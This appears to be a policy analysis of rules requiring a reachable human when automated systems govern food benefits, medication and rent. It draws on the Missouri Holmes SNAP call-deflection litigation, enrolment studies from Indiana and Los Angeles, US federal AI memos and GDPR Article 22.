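# Requirements to Provide a Reachable Human When Automated Systems Control Rent, Medication or Food Benefits

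## Automated decisions about rent, medicine and food, and what it means to reach a person

A reachability requirement is a legal duty to let a person affected by an automated system reach a human, within a stated time if the rule sets one. Legislators have mostly discussed it as a matter of customer service, where failure usually means an hour on hold. But when the system controls a critical need, meaning food, medication or housing, even a short interruption can do serious harm.

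Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where state agencies automate food benefits and public health insurance, insurers and pharmacies automate access to medicine, and landlords buy software that screens tenants and collects rent. These organisations answer to different laws and have different reasons for automating, but people have a similar experience with all of them. They get a result from a letter, a phone menu or a web page, and it is often unclear who could change it.

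### Food

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives low-income households a monthly sum on a card that can be used only to buy food. The benefit averaged $188.30 per person per month in fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). The US Department of Agriculture oversees the program, while the states decide who qualifies and issue the benefits under federal rules.

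Software handles a SNAP case at several points. The state's eligibility system takes in the application, compares the household's stated income with other records and calculates the benefit. Slightly different income figures on two aid applications can be enough to push an eligible person out, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Next comes an interview, commonly by phone, which the agency's software may schedule. A household that misses it can lose the benefit without anyone finding it ineligible, which is called a procedural denial. *SNAP cuts in Arizona tied to missed DES phone interviews* (Sanchez, 2026) links Arizona's losses to missed interviews and dropped calls. People who call the agency reach a phone menu first. Some states are also adding AI-assisted chatbots, so far for questions about eligibility for public health insurance.

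A newer kind of tool checks the caseworkers' files. *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (States Newsroom, March 2026) reported that Michigan had begun using AI to review more cases. The state's tool, MiCARA, looks for inconsistencies before a caseworker approves a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*), which is less than $9 a review. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Nevada's software gives each suspected error a risk score so that staff can take the most likely ones first, and the state says the software has caused no wrongful denials or delays.

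States have a financial reason to buy these tools. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover 5 to 15 percent of benefit costs, and the national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent. The rate includes overpayments and underpayments but not eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away, because the government measures those mistakes separately. As the finance writer Michael Ryan told Blake, a state could therefore lower its error rate while an eligible family goes without groceries.

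### Medicine

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. States run it under federal rules, and many pay private companies to manage coverage.

An automated system can keep a person from getting medicine by denying them health insurance, before any question about a particular drug comes up. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was denied Medicaid in 2025 because of an error in the state's benefits system, even though she was eligible. Noon, a former bank manager, contested the denial for months before the state reversed it.

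For people with insurance, the obstacle is often prior authorization: the insurer must approve a drug or treatment before it will pay. If the insurer refuses or the request stalls, the patient can pay the full price, wait, or go without. Private insurers have automated these decisions for years, including in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance for older and disabled people. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) discusses a federal plan to bring AI-based prior authorization into Medicare itself in some states. It also examines the algorithms that decide who gets Medicaid home care, which includes help with taking medication. Five states' algorithms gave markedly different results for the same person, although all five applied the same federal requirement.

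The pharmacy phone line is the last stage. The software company mdhub sells an AI voice agent that takes refill calls around the clock, answers questions about status and logistics, and drafts refills for a clinician to approve. On its product page, *Medication Refill Line*, mdhub gives its own figure of 70 to 80 percent for the share of these calls that involve routine logistics, and promises that no patient will wait on hold. Other services still have people answer, but sort the calls. Blue Shield of California's *How to resolve issues & get support* directs members first to unlicensed representatives, available by phone or chat at any hour, who can transfer callers to a pharmacist.

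### Rent

A renter usually encounters automation before moving in. Screening companies gather credit, court and criminal records and send the landlord a report, sometimes with a score or a recommendation. An applicant may learn only that they were rejected, which can happen because the report included the eviction record of a stranger with a similar name.

After the lease begins, the software is simpler. A payment portal records the rent and adds a late fee if the money does not register in time. The same system can automatically send a notice of arrears, which may be the first formal step towards eviction. For tenants with housing assistance, the agency's system also calculates their share of the rent from their reported income, and an outdated wage figure can make that share too high. A tenant whose payment is posted to the wrong account needs a person who can move it, even though few people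 would call a rent ledger artificial intelligence.

### How many people these systems reach

The most comprehensive count is in *Inescapable AI*, a November 2024 report by the US advocacy group TechTonic Justice. The report concludes that AI decides some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million people with incomes below twice the federal poverty line.

| Need | Where the automation sits | Low-income people exposed |
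|---|---|---|
| Food | SNAP eligibility, enrolment and fraud detection | 42 million |
| Medicine | Medicaid eligibility, home-care decisions and prior authorization | 73 million |
| Medicine | Prior authorization in private insurance | 30.6 million |
| Medicine | Prior authorization in Medicare Advantage | 16.5 million |
| Housing | Landlords' background screening | 39.8 million, in 16.3 million households |

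One person can receive SNAP and Medicaid and also rent a home, so the rows overlap and cannot be added to get a total. The housing row covers only screening. TechTonic Justice adds, without giving a number, that rent-setting algorithms and surveillance technology affect additional people.

The group uses what it calls a broad definition of AI, covering technology of any sophistication. It also uses "exposed" broadly, since its 42 million for food is about the size of the whole SNAP caseload at the time, which the Congressional Research Service puts at a monthly average of 42.4 million for fiscal year 2025. The figure is best read as the number of people in a programme that uses automation somewhere. It does not measure how many of them a machine turned down, or turned down wrongly. It is also out of date, as FRAC's *SNAP Participation Dashboard* (2026), which the anti-hunger group compiles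 from federal data, shows 36.35 million participants in June 2026.

The breadth is less of a defect for a reachability requirement than it would be in a study of machine learning, because someone whose benefit has stopped needs a person to fix the problem whether a neural network or a mistyped income limit caused it.

### A four-hour call

During the COVID-19 pandemic, California State Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur called a pharmacy to get medication for his mother, but nobody answered. He eventually drove there, still on hold, to show the staff that the call had lasted four hours, according to ABC 10's *California Bill Proposes a 5-Minute Limit on Customer Service Hold Times*. In GovTech's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent*, Zbur describes waiting hours to get a basic prescription filled and resolving the problem in person. The experience led to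 AB 1609, the California law that gives large companies 15 minutes to connect a customer to a live agent, according to Lee's *Customer Service Wait Times* (2026).

Neither account mentions an automated decision that could be reconsidered or appealed. The pharmacy did not answer its phone, and getting around that required a car and a free afternoon, which many people who need medicine do not have. The case also weakens the argument for always preferring humans to machines, because an automated refill line would have answered at once, and that might have been enough for a basic prescription. Zbur accepts that chatbots can handle simple questions such as opening hours, but wants a person available for complicated ones.

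### Contact, review, oversight and appeal

"A human in the loop" can refer to at least four different things. Human contact is a live exchange with a person, whether or not that person can change anything. Human review means that a person with the power to change a particular decision reconsiders it. Human oversight means that the operator's staff monitor the system, which does not in itself give the affected person a way to contact anyone. An appeal is a formal challenge, under set rules and deadlines, before a body that can overturn the decision.

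Suppose an eligibility system stops a woman's SNAP benefit because it has counted her brother's wages as hers. The state could provide any one of the four and nothing else:

- With contact alone, an operator answers in three minutes and can read her file but not alter it.
- With review alone, a caseworker rechecking that week's terminations notices the wages and restores the benefit. She had no way to ask for this and learns of it when her card works again.
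- With oversight alone, an analyst sees too many false wage matches and corrects the matching rule for next month. Her own case stays closed.
- With appeal alone, she has a right to a hearing and posts the form, but it arrives a day late and the hearings office rejects it. Nobody has looked at the wages.

An appeal that goes ahead includes a review, but the right to appeal doesn't guarantee that the review will happen, or that it will happen before the person runs out of food.

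The same gaps appear in real cases. KevinMD's *Health insurer I want my 8 hours and 6 minutes back* (2020) describes a patient who needed seizure drugs and had plenty of contact with the insurer's staff. They passed the patient daily from customer care to pharmacy benefits to clinical intake to coordination of benefits, and gave different reasons for the refusal. The pharmacy submitted the claim 39 times in about a month.

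Michigan has said of MiCARA that a human specialist remains responsible for every eligibility decision. This assurance covers who decides and who oversees the tool, but it does not give applicants anyone to call. Such safeguards still matter. According to The Nation's *We All Hate AI*, an earlier Michigan system accused people of unemployment fraud with no human review of its findings. When the state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud determinations, it found that 93 percent involved no fraud.

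Appeals have a poor record of correcting errors at scale. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used automated income calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a study of Australian social services, reports that independent tribunals had the expertise to find the errors but corrected only 0.05 percent of them, and only for people with the means to pursue a case. It contrasts this with a Swedish student-aid programme in which case officers explained the figures and let people correct wrong information on the spot, so that contact and review happened together. Osman and colleagues note that in Medicaid home care, a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged, so the next person has to appeal the same fault. Repairing the system takes oversight or a collective lawsuit, as well as a remedy for the individual.

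### The working parts of a reachability requirement

A rule that promises access to a human has to settle six matters.

- Coverage: which organisations and systems owe the duty. A rule limited to decisions by AI would have missed Zbur's call, and one limited to private companies would miss the state agencies that run SNAP.
- Channel: how a person gets through, whether by phone, chat or at a counter, and how easy the option is to find. A phone line is little use to someone who has run out of minutes, and a web chat excludes people without internet access.
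- Time limit: the response-time limit is the longest time a rule allows between asking for a human and being connected to one. The drafters have to decide whether the clock starts when the call does or only once the caller has got through the menu, and whether a promised call back stops it.
- Staffing: enough trained people, at the hours when others need them. Software can take any number of calls at once, whereas each extra human conversation needs somebody free to have it.
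- Authority: what the person who answers can see, explain and change. When an Arkansas algorithm cut home-care hours, families who asked why heard that "the computer did it", as The Nation reports. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. Authority also affects restoration time, the time from a human's decision to the moment the food, medicine or tenancy is actually secure again.
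- Enforcement: who checks compliance, what a breach costs, and whether the person left waiting can bring a claim. All of this depends on records, and average waiting time is a weak one by itself. If callers who give up drop out of the average, a line can look quick because so many people hung up, so a regulator also needs the abandonment rate, the share of callers who hang up before a person answers.

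## What happens when people cannot reach anyone

A household can miss out on food benefits because nobody answers the agency's phone. If the applicant cannot get through, the required interview may not happen, the deadline may pass, and the agency may issue a procedural denial. The household may then have to find money for food elsewhere or eat less. However, callers might get through on a second try, the agency might extend the deadline, and the people who drop out might not have qualified anyway.

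### How a busy line closes a case

The fullest record comes from Missouri, where Mary Holmes and others sued the Department of Social Services in February 2022. Judge Douglas Harpool of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri ruled for them in May 2024, and the order in *Holmes v. Knodell* describes the phone system in detail.

Missouri has federal permission to leave the timing of interviews to the applicant. The department sends a letter asking the applicant to call within five days. It then sends a second letter warning that it will deny the application unless the interview takes place within 30 days of the application date. Software checks each caller's case and, if an interview is due, tries to place the call in the interview queue. When the queue exceeds its set length, the software estimates the wait and adds a margin (two hours in May 2023). If the total runs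 past closing time, the caller hears a recording and the call disconnects. The department called this deflecting a call. The lines were open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of 2023 the deflections routinely started by 2 p.m.

In July 2023 the system deflected 64,053 calls to the interview line, and callers in the queue waited more than 50 minutes on average for an answer. Of the calls that reached the queue, 32 percent ended with the caller hanging up. Earlier that year the department had rewritten the recording to suggest the website, live chat or a local office, and had begun to log deflected calls as "redirected", although these callers still could not do the interview.

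The other ways to reach someone were limited. The department's automatic dialler rang most applicants once, the day after their application entered the system. Anyone who pressed 2, for "no time to talk now", never got another call, and anyone who pressed 1 could still end up on hold. Applicants could book a phone appointment, but there were only 15 slots an hour statewide for all kinds of business, and the phone system offered them only to callers who had already reached a queue. Of the 123 local offices, 79 had one or two staff. Holmes, who has throat cancer and no reliable transport, paid a relative to drive her to a local office in January 2022. Staff took her application but told her they were not doing interviews.

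Denise Davis, another plaintiff, applied three times. On some calls she waited two or three hours while the queue ahead of her shrank from more than 700 people to fewer than 100. Then a recording told her to try again later, and the system disconnected her. She tried the department's web chat twice, and both times it directed her to the call centre.

In Missouri, the eligibility system automatically denies an application on day 30 if the applicant has not had an interview, however often they have called to try to get one.

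The state did not dispute that Holmes and Davis were eligible, and it approved both after they got interviews. Early in the case, Harpool suggested that the two sides' lawyers set up a direct channel for people who were stuck. The plaintiffs' lawyers passed on just over three dozen names, and the department promptly scheduled an interview for each. So the department could arrange interviews quickly once a request reached someone able to act on it, although people who find a lawyer are not typical applicants.

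### How many applications end this way

In 2018–2019, Los Angeles County approved 43.5 percent of SNAP applications and denied 33.7 percent over missed interviews, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. It denied another 8.3 percent for missing proof of income and 6.5 percent because the household was ineligible. Missed interviews therefore accounted for about three in five denials, about five times as many as ineligibility.

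The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarises a study that found a similar pattern in about a decade of records from one unnamed state. The state denied 35 percent of new applications on procedural grounds, almost as many as it approved. It also denied 32 percent of recertifications, the renewals at which recipients prove they still qualify. These figures cover every kind of procedural failure, including lost forms and late documents, so they are an upper limit on what better phone access could fix.

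It is unclear whether Missouri's figures are shares of denials or of applications. The 2024 order says interview failures made up more than half of all denials in July 2023, but elsewhere it refers to a month in 2023 when half of all applications failed for this reason. The difference is large, since half of the denials is only a quarter of the applications if a state denies half its applications. Judge Harpool later presented a figure of 48.22 percent for March 2025 as a share of applications, although the monthly reports it came from were supposed to give a share of denials.

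Many of these households would probably have kept their benefits if someone had interviewed them, though some would have had too much income to qualify. In the unnamed state, people with no earnings lost their benefits for procedural reasons at renewal as often as everyone else, although their low incomes meant that they very probably still qualified. Homonoff and Somerville's *Program Recertification Costs* compares SNAP recipients whose interviews were scheduled at different points in the month. A later date leaves less time to rebook a missed interview before the deadline. Recipients with later dates were over 20 percent less likely to renew, and those who failed to renew because of the later date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Interview dates are unrelated to household income, so ineligibility does not easily explain the gap.

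Many of those households were soon back on SNAP, which shortened the harm. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities points out that re-enrolling a family takes considerably more staff time than renewing its benefit, so an office that loses people because it cannot answer the phone has more work when they reapply.

### Making contact easier: the Los Angeles trial

A randomised trial is the best test of whether access to an interviewer changes who gets benefits, because chance decides which applicants get easier access. *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 65,000 SNAP applicants in Los Angeles. The agency usually assigns the interview time, but the trial gave some applicants access to flexible interviews, which they could start by contacting the agency when it suited them.

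Approvals rose by six percentage points, early approvals doubled, and long-term participation in the programme increased. The county's usual approval rate is 43.5 percent, so the rise is roughly one extra approval for every seven. Everyone in the trial faced the same eligibility rules and had to be interviewed, so this is the clearest evidence that the interview arrangements themselves keep eligible people out.

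The effect is also modest compared with the problem. Even if every extra approval went to someone who would otherwise have missed the interview, the six-point increase is less than a fifth of the 33.7 percent whom the county turned away for missing it. Some of the rest may have found other help, changed their minds or expected to be refused.

Letting applicants choose when to call, as the trial did, helps only if someone answers. Missouri had adopted much the same idea, allowing applicants to call for an interview whenever they liked, but tens of thousands of those calls a month never reached anyone.

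### Making contact harder: Indiana's automated offices

In December 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process applications for SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a small cash benefit for families with children. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Before the change, each family had a local caseworker who met them and took them through the application. Afterwards, people applied online or by phone and spoke to a different operator each time.

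IBM's system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves between October 2007 and May 2008. Then it ran into so much trouble that the state halted the expansion, and in December 2009 Indiana ended the contract. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the unfinished rollout as a natural experiment, with records on nearly three million recipients. They compared the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change over the same months in the others, leaving out the two most populous counties, which were too unlike the rest. In simplified form, their estimate comes from this equation:

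log(y_ct) = μ_c + λ_t + βD_ct + γX_ct + ε_ct

y_ct is enrolment in county c in month t. μ_c accounts for lasting differences between counties, and λ_t accounts for whatever affected the whole state that month, such as a recession or a new federal rule. X_ct covers population changes, and ε_ct is what remains unexplained. D_ct switches from 0 to 1 when the county gets IBM's system, so β is the system's effect. The method works only if enrolment in the two groups of counties would have moved in parallel without the system. Their SNAP enrolment had moved closely together for the previous 18 years, which supports that assumption.

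| Programme | Change in people enrolled, one year after automation | Average change over three years | Average change over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −10.1% | −7.4% |
| TANF | −24% | −19.0% | −13.2% |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2.7% |

The three programmes served different people, so the gaps between them might reflect who was enrolled. Wu and Meyer checked this by following people who received all three benefits at the start. Over three years, these people's TANF enrolment fell by 11.5 percent and their SNAP enrolment by 4.2 percent, while their Medicaid enrolment barely changed. TANF, which they were most likely to lose, also required the most frequent contact with the agency. Recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, whereas Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year.

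In the Indiana counties with automated systems, people who dropped out of SNAP at renewal had past incomes 7.9 percent lower than those who left SNAP in the other counties, and disability rates 5.1 percent higher. But the system seems to have deterred better-off people from joining, since new recipients in the automated counties were poorer and more often disabled than new recipients elsewhere. That result gives some support to an old argument in economics that hurdles can be useful because those who need help least will give up first. A reachability requirement that covered only new applications would miss the people who dropped out at renewal, whom Indiana's system hurt most.

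The 15 percent fall in SNAP enrolment reflects all the changes together, and the study design cannot separate their effects, so it would be wrong to quote the figure as the effect of unanswered phones alone. Callers overwhelmed the call centres, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. But IBM's system also lost documents, with the backlog reaching nearly 283,000 by early 2009, and staff treated mistakes on forms as a refusal to cooperate. The denial notices did not identify the mistake. Some workers recommended denials early to make their processing times look better. The fall in enrolment is still relevant to a reachability requirement, because a caseworker who knew the family could have caught many of these errors.

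### Closing the office

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closing of some US Social Security Administration field offices, where staff help people file disability claims. The closings took away human help but did not involve a new computer system. Deshpande and Li used them as a natural experiment and found that the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent and stayed down. The declines were largest among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

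Applications fell by only 10 percent. The number of recipients fell by a larger share, which means that the closings disproportionately kept out people who would have qualified under the agency's own standards.

Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the neighbouring offices mattered more than the extra travel. People who had lost their local office went to the next one, where everybody then had a harder time getting help. Missouri's phone and in-person channels were connected in a similar way, since Davis rang her local office to book an interview in person and the phone system transferred her straight back to the call centre.

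Losing access to staff can reduce enrolment in food benefits as well as disability benefits, even when the rules and the decision-maker stay the same. The 16 percent figure should not be applied to food benefits, however, because disability claims are longer and more medical than SNAP applications.

### What the courts did in Missouri

Harpool's 2024 order required monthly reports on waits, deflected calls and interview denials. Mediation failed in February 2025. In March 2025, the interview line's average wait was 49 minutes 37 seconds, and its longest was over six hours. The system deflected 50,488 calls, and 15,896 callers hung up after waiting an average of 37 minutes. Deflections had fallen by about a fifth since July 2023, but the judge saw no progress.

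In *Holmes v. Bax* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, 2025), the same case under a new department director's name, Harpool set two targets. The department was to keep waits to 20 minutes or less for 90 percent of callers, and to reject no more than 20 percent of applications because the applicant had not been interviewed. The second target would still have let the state turn away one applicant in five without deciding whether they qualified.

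The order also told the department to stop denying people who had made "reasonable attempts". An applicant would meet that test by, for example, being deflected on more than one call, waiting over 15 minutes on two calls, visiting a local office or booking an appointment. The department could identify these applicants from its phone records, so it could have kept their cases open before hiring anyone.

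Missouri appealed. According to Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit*, its lawyer argued that the plaintiffs had no injury left to remedy because they were all receiving benefits by then. The state also objected that Harpool had treated three people's claims as a class action and ordered far more than they needed. At the April 2026 hearing, Judge David Stras suggested a narrow injunction instead, with penalties for contempt if the state disobeyed it.

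On August 19, 2026, the appeals court upheld the most important part of the decision. Shepherd (2026), writing for the three judges in *Holmes v. Bax*, held that Missouri had violated Holmes's and Davis's constitutional right to due process by denying them food benefits over interviews they could not get. The court used the standard three-part test, which weighs the person's interest (here, food), the risk of a wrong decision and the burden on the government. On the risk of error, Missouri argued that applicants could ask for a hearing after a denial. The judges relied on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 Supreme Court decision on cutting off welfare, to answer that a later hearing is inadequate when the benefit pays for essential food. They considered the cost of giving people real access to interviews "comparatively modest".

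This ruling is about as close as US constitutional law has come to recognising a right to get through on the phone. However, the plaintiffs asked only for usable access to an interview that the state itself required, not for a new procedure, and the ruling sets no maximum waiting time.

The court ruled against the plaintiffs on most means of enforcement. Federal law tells states to give SNAP applicants "timely, accurate, and fair service", but the court held that individuals cannot sue under that provision. It said the usual remedy is for the federal government to withhold money from the state. The judges removed the advocacy group Empower Missouri from the case because spending money to oppose a policy does not count as a legal injury. They also cancelled the injunction, including both targets, and sent the case back to Harpool. After four and a half years, two people had established that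 the state violated their rights, but no court order limited how long Missouri could leave other applicants waiting.

### Arizona in 2026

Arizona had the largest fall in food-benefit recipients of any state, according to *Glendale mom waits weeks for SNAP benefits* (Williams, 2026). In September, Sanchez reported dropped calls and missed interviews there that closely resemble those in the Missouri record.

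The case Williams followed went wrong at a later step. Monique Moody applied in June. By early August she had called repeatedly, completed two interviews and visited the ombudsman's office, which handles complaints about state agencies, but she still had no decision. She had reached people several times but needed someone who could finish the case, so a faster answer on the phone would not have been enough.

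Problems with Arizona's call centre cannot explain all of the state's losses, because SNAP participation was also falling nationally. Determining how many Arizonans lost food benefits because nobody answered would require matching call records to denials, as the Missouri lawsuit did for its plaintiffs.

### Separating unreachable staff from other causes

New work rules are another possible explanation. *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden, and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) examined what happened in one state when the requirements for adults without dependants were lifted. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the overall denial rate was 65 percent with the work rules in force and 60 percent without them, and procedural denials accounted for the whole difference. Work rules therefore exclude people partly through paperwork, including some who meet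 the rules. But the denial rate was still 60 percent without the rules, so they don't explain most of the denials.

Demands for documents can have the same effect. Missouri began requiring more proof of housing costs, child care costs and financial resources on October 1, 2026, according to KOMU 8's *Missouri SNAP recipients to face new verification requirements Oct. 1* (2026). A household that cannot produce the papers may lose its benefit even if the agency answers its call immediately. If denials in Missouri rise after that date, unanswered calls won't necessarily be the cause. The new requirements also add to the number of calls, because people who do not understand a new form will call to ask about it.

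Budget cuts are different because much of the harm they do comes from unanswered calls. Missouri's department estimated in early 2023 that it needed about 400 people working only on interview calls to meet the private industry's standard. It had between 200 and 300, who also handled general questions, appointments, texts and online chat. The federal government pays all of the benefits and at least half of the administrative costs, and Harpool noted that the state had cut taxes during the same period. Since the shortage of money led to the unanswered calls, it makes little sense to treat them as competing causes of a denial. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because a response-time limit would not fix the shortage of staff needed to meet it.

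Missouri's software ended calls when the queue was too long and closed cases when the deadline arrived, and both were settings that the department had chosen. It did not misjudge anyone's income. A caseworker with a paper file could have applied the same 30-day rule just as strictly, but the software could apply it to tens of thousands of people without anyone noticing that an applicant had called 15 times. In Indiana, automation and the loss of caseworkers came at the same time, so their effects cannot be separated. The Los Angeles trial and the Social Security closings show the effect of access more clearly because they changed people's access to staff without handing decisions to a machine. In both, enrolment rose and fell with access.

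The evidence for the chain is strong in food benefits, but the size of the effect varies by setting. The six-point gain in Los Angeles is the best estimate of the effect of easier interviews alone. The larger falls in Indiana and around the closed offices come from broader losses of help.

### Medicine and rent

The evidence is thinner for medicine. The closest is Indiana's Medicaid result, which is the least certain of the three. The 2.8 percent average fall in enrolment is only weakly significant, and it loses significance altogether when Wu and Meyer account for neighbouring counties switching over together. However, four years after the state scrapped IBM's system, Medicaid enrolment in the automated counties was still 2 percent lower than in the others, while TANF enrolment had recovered fully.

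Enrolment records also do not show whether people who lose insurance miss doses. Some will pay for their medicine themselves, get it from a clinic or re-enrol before they run out. Individual accounts show that the harm happens, but not how often. In Indiana, a woman with terminal cancer was in hospital on the day of her renewal interview. She called IBM's call centre to explain and reached a person, but she still lost her Medicaid and then her SNAP. The insurer's customer who spent weeks trying to get seizure drugs had the same experience with a private company.

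The best evidence on rent is indirect. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel) linked SNAP records to credit reports and used differences in interview flexibility, some of them set by experiment. Households that went without SNAP for procedural reasons ended up with more debt, more missed payments and lower credit scores.

A family that has to buy its own groceries has less money for rent, so some of those households may well have fallen behind. Landlords' screening companies also collect credit records, so someone whose credit score fell after they could not get through for a food interview might later be turned down for a flat. These effects are plausible, but credit reports do not show whether anyone lost a home, or what happened to tenants who could not reach a person to correct a rent ledger.

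## Rights to human review in AI and data protection law

The Missouri plaintiffs relied on the Constitution, and the appeals court set no maximum wait. Governments have written separate rules for automated decisions, and many of these give the affected person some access to a human, usually through human review. Few of the rules set a deadline for the review, and those that do allow weeks. None of the binding rules limits how long a person can wait to speak to someone.

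### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022 the White House published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which sets out five principles for automated systems. It is the most demanding text on human review, but it has no legal force. Under the fifth principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favour of a person, where appropriate, and should have "timely human consideration and remedy" when the system fails, makes an error or produces a result they want to contest.

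What counts as timely depends on the system. In time-critical systems, a person should be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. The examples are voting, building access, critical parts of healthcare, and anything that can withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty. A pharmacy's refill system would probably qualify, and so might a rent portal that adds late fees automatically. The list is open-ended and does not mention food benefits, but a family with no money for groceries has at least as strong a claim to urgent help as someone locked out of a building.

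Under the Blueprint, if a human overrules the system, the organisation should also enter the new decision everywhere the old one appears, undo the consequences and take steps to prevent the same error. In one of the White House's examples, a patient could not get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without.

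Under the Blueprint, organisations should publish the number of requests for a human, the number of repeat requests, and the mean and maximum waits. Missouri's court-ordered reports show why both waits matter, since the longest wait on its interview line in March 2025 was more than seven times the average. The Blueprint's list omits the abandonment rate, although a count of repeat requests would include some callers who hung up and tried again.

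The White House was too optimistic about public benefits. It wrote that governments that automated access to benefits had generally kept their older paper and phone processes. Missouri also had a phone process, but many callers could not get through.

### Federal agencies' own use of AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, can give federal agencies binding instructions. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace how the Blueprint directly influenced the memo that OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024. That memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), required agencies, where practicable, to give people harmed by an AI decision timely human consideration, and to let them opt out in favour of a human. OMB kept the Blueprint's idea of a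 fallback but dropped its call for immediate help in urgent cases.

In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which kept a version of the same duty. Agencies must give people affected by AI-enabled decisions "timely human review" and a chance to appeal, when appropriate, and can adapt an existing appeals process to do so. The new memo removed the general opt-out, and only people in pilot programmes get a choice about taking part, when possible.

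The duty applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to services. Vought lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including some that affect eligibility for federal benefits, access to public housing and the allocation of care in public insurance. Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place, after which they must stop using any high-impact AI that lacks them.

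The memo has several limits that matter for a reachability requirement:

- It covers only federal agencies' own use of AI. State agencies decide SNAP and Medicaid cases, so the largest food and health programmes for poor people are mostly outside it. A clearer case is the federal plan to use AI for prior authorization in Medicare.
- Its definition of AI excludes software whose behaviour comes only from rules that people wrote. Missouri's automatic denial on day 30 is a rule of that kind, and would not count even if a federal agency ran it.
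- An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Small, short pilots can also be exempt if that officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the safeguards to them where practicable.
- It creates no rights for the public. A person who waits months for the promised review cannot sue to enforce the memo.

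### Automation in SNAP

The US Department of Agriculture has more influence over food benefits, because it pays for them and supervises the states. In April 2024 it issued a framework for state and local governments that use AI in its benefit programmes (USDA, 2024). The framework's remit included identifying when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer and when they could get other customer support "from a human being". Including customer support is unusual, because most of the rules in this area cover review but not ordinary contact.

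The framework changed little in practice. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs SNAP, explained that the framework did not replace existing rules on appeals or staffing and did not address problems that exist with or without AI. An unanswered phone is one of those problems. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework in January 2025.

A month later, the agency sent states a memo on what they may automate, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2025). States only have to notify the agency before using bots that follow fixed rules or the kinds of phone and chat agents listed in the memo. They need advance approval for AI that goes further, and for tools that flag case records for extra review, a description that fits Michigan's MiCARA. A state seeking approval must explain how the tool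 will affect access to the programme and how staff could audit what it did in a particular case if the person appealed.

One listed tool, a Texas bot, compares SNAP cases with death records. If someone who lives alone exactly matches a record, the bot updates the case and sends a notice that the benefit will stop. If the record is wrong, a living person receives the notice and needs to reach someone before the payments end. SNAP's older rules on notices and hearings still protect that person, but the memo adds no right to speak to anyone and no time limit. Another listed tool, Arizona's voice agent, routes callers and takes some of their reports. A state can therefore put software between callers and its staff by notifying the agency.

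APHSA (2025), the association of state human services agencies, reported in August that SNAP policy did not allow AI to make decisions. It also ran three focus groups with current or recent SNAP recipients, who wanted skilled people involved at every stage. A ban on automated decisions gives them part of what they wanted, because a state employee still decides each case.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

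Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits organisations from making a decision about a person based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it.

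The right to human intervention comes from the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. Welfare agencies normally act under legislation, so a person who loses a benefit depends on the safeguards in national law, while a tenant whose landlord automates a contract decision can invoke the rights listed in the GDPR.

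The word "solely" narrows the right considerably. A company can avoid Article 22 by having an employee really weigh the computer's output before deciding. For years, credit agencies also argued that they only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions.

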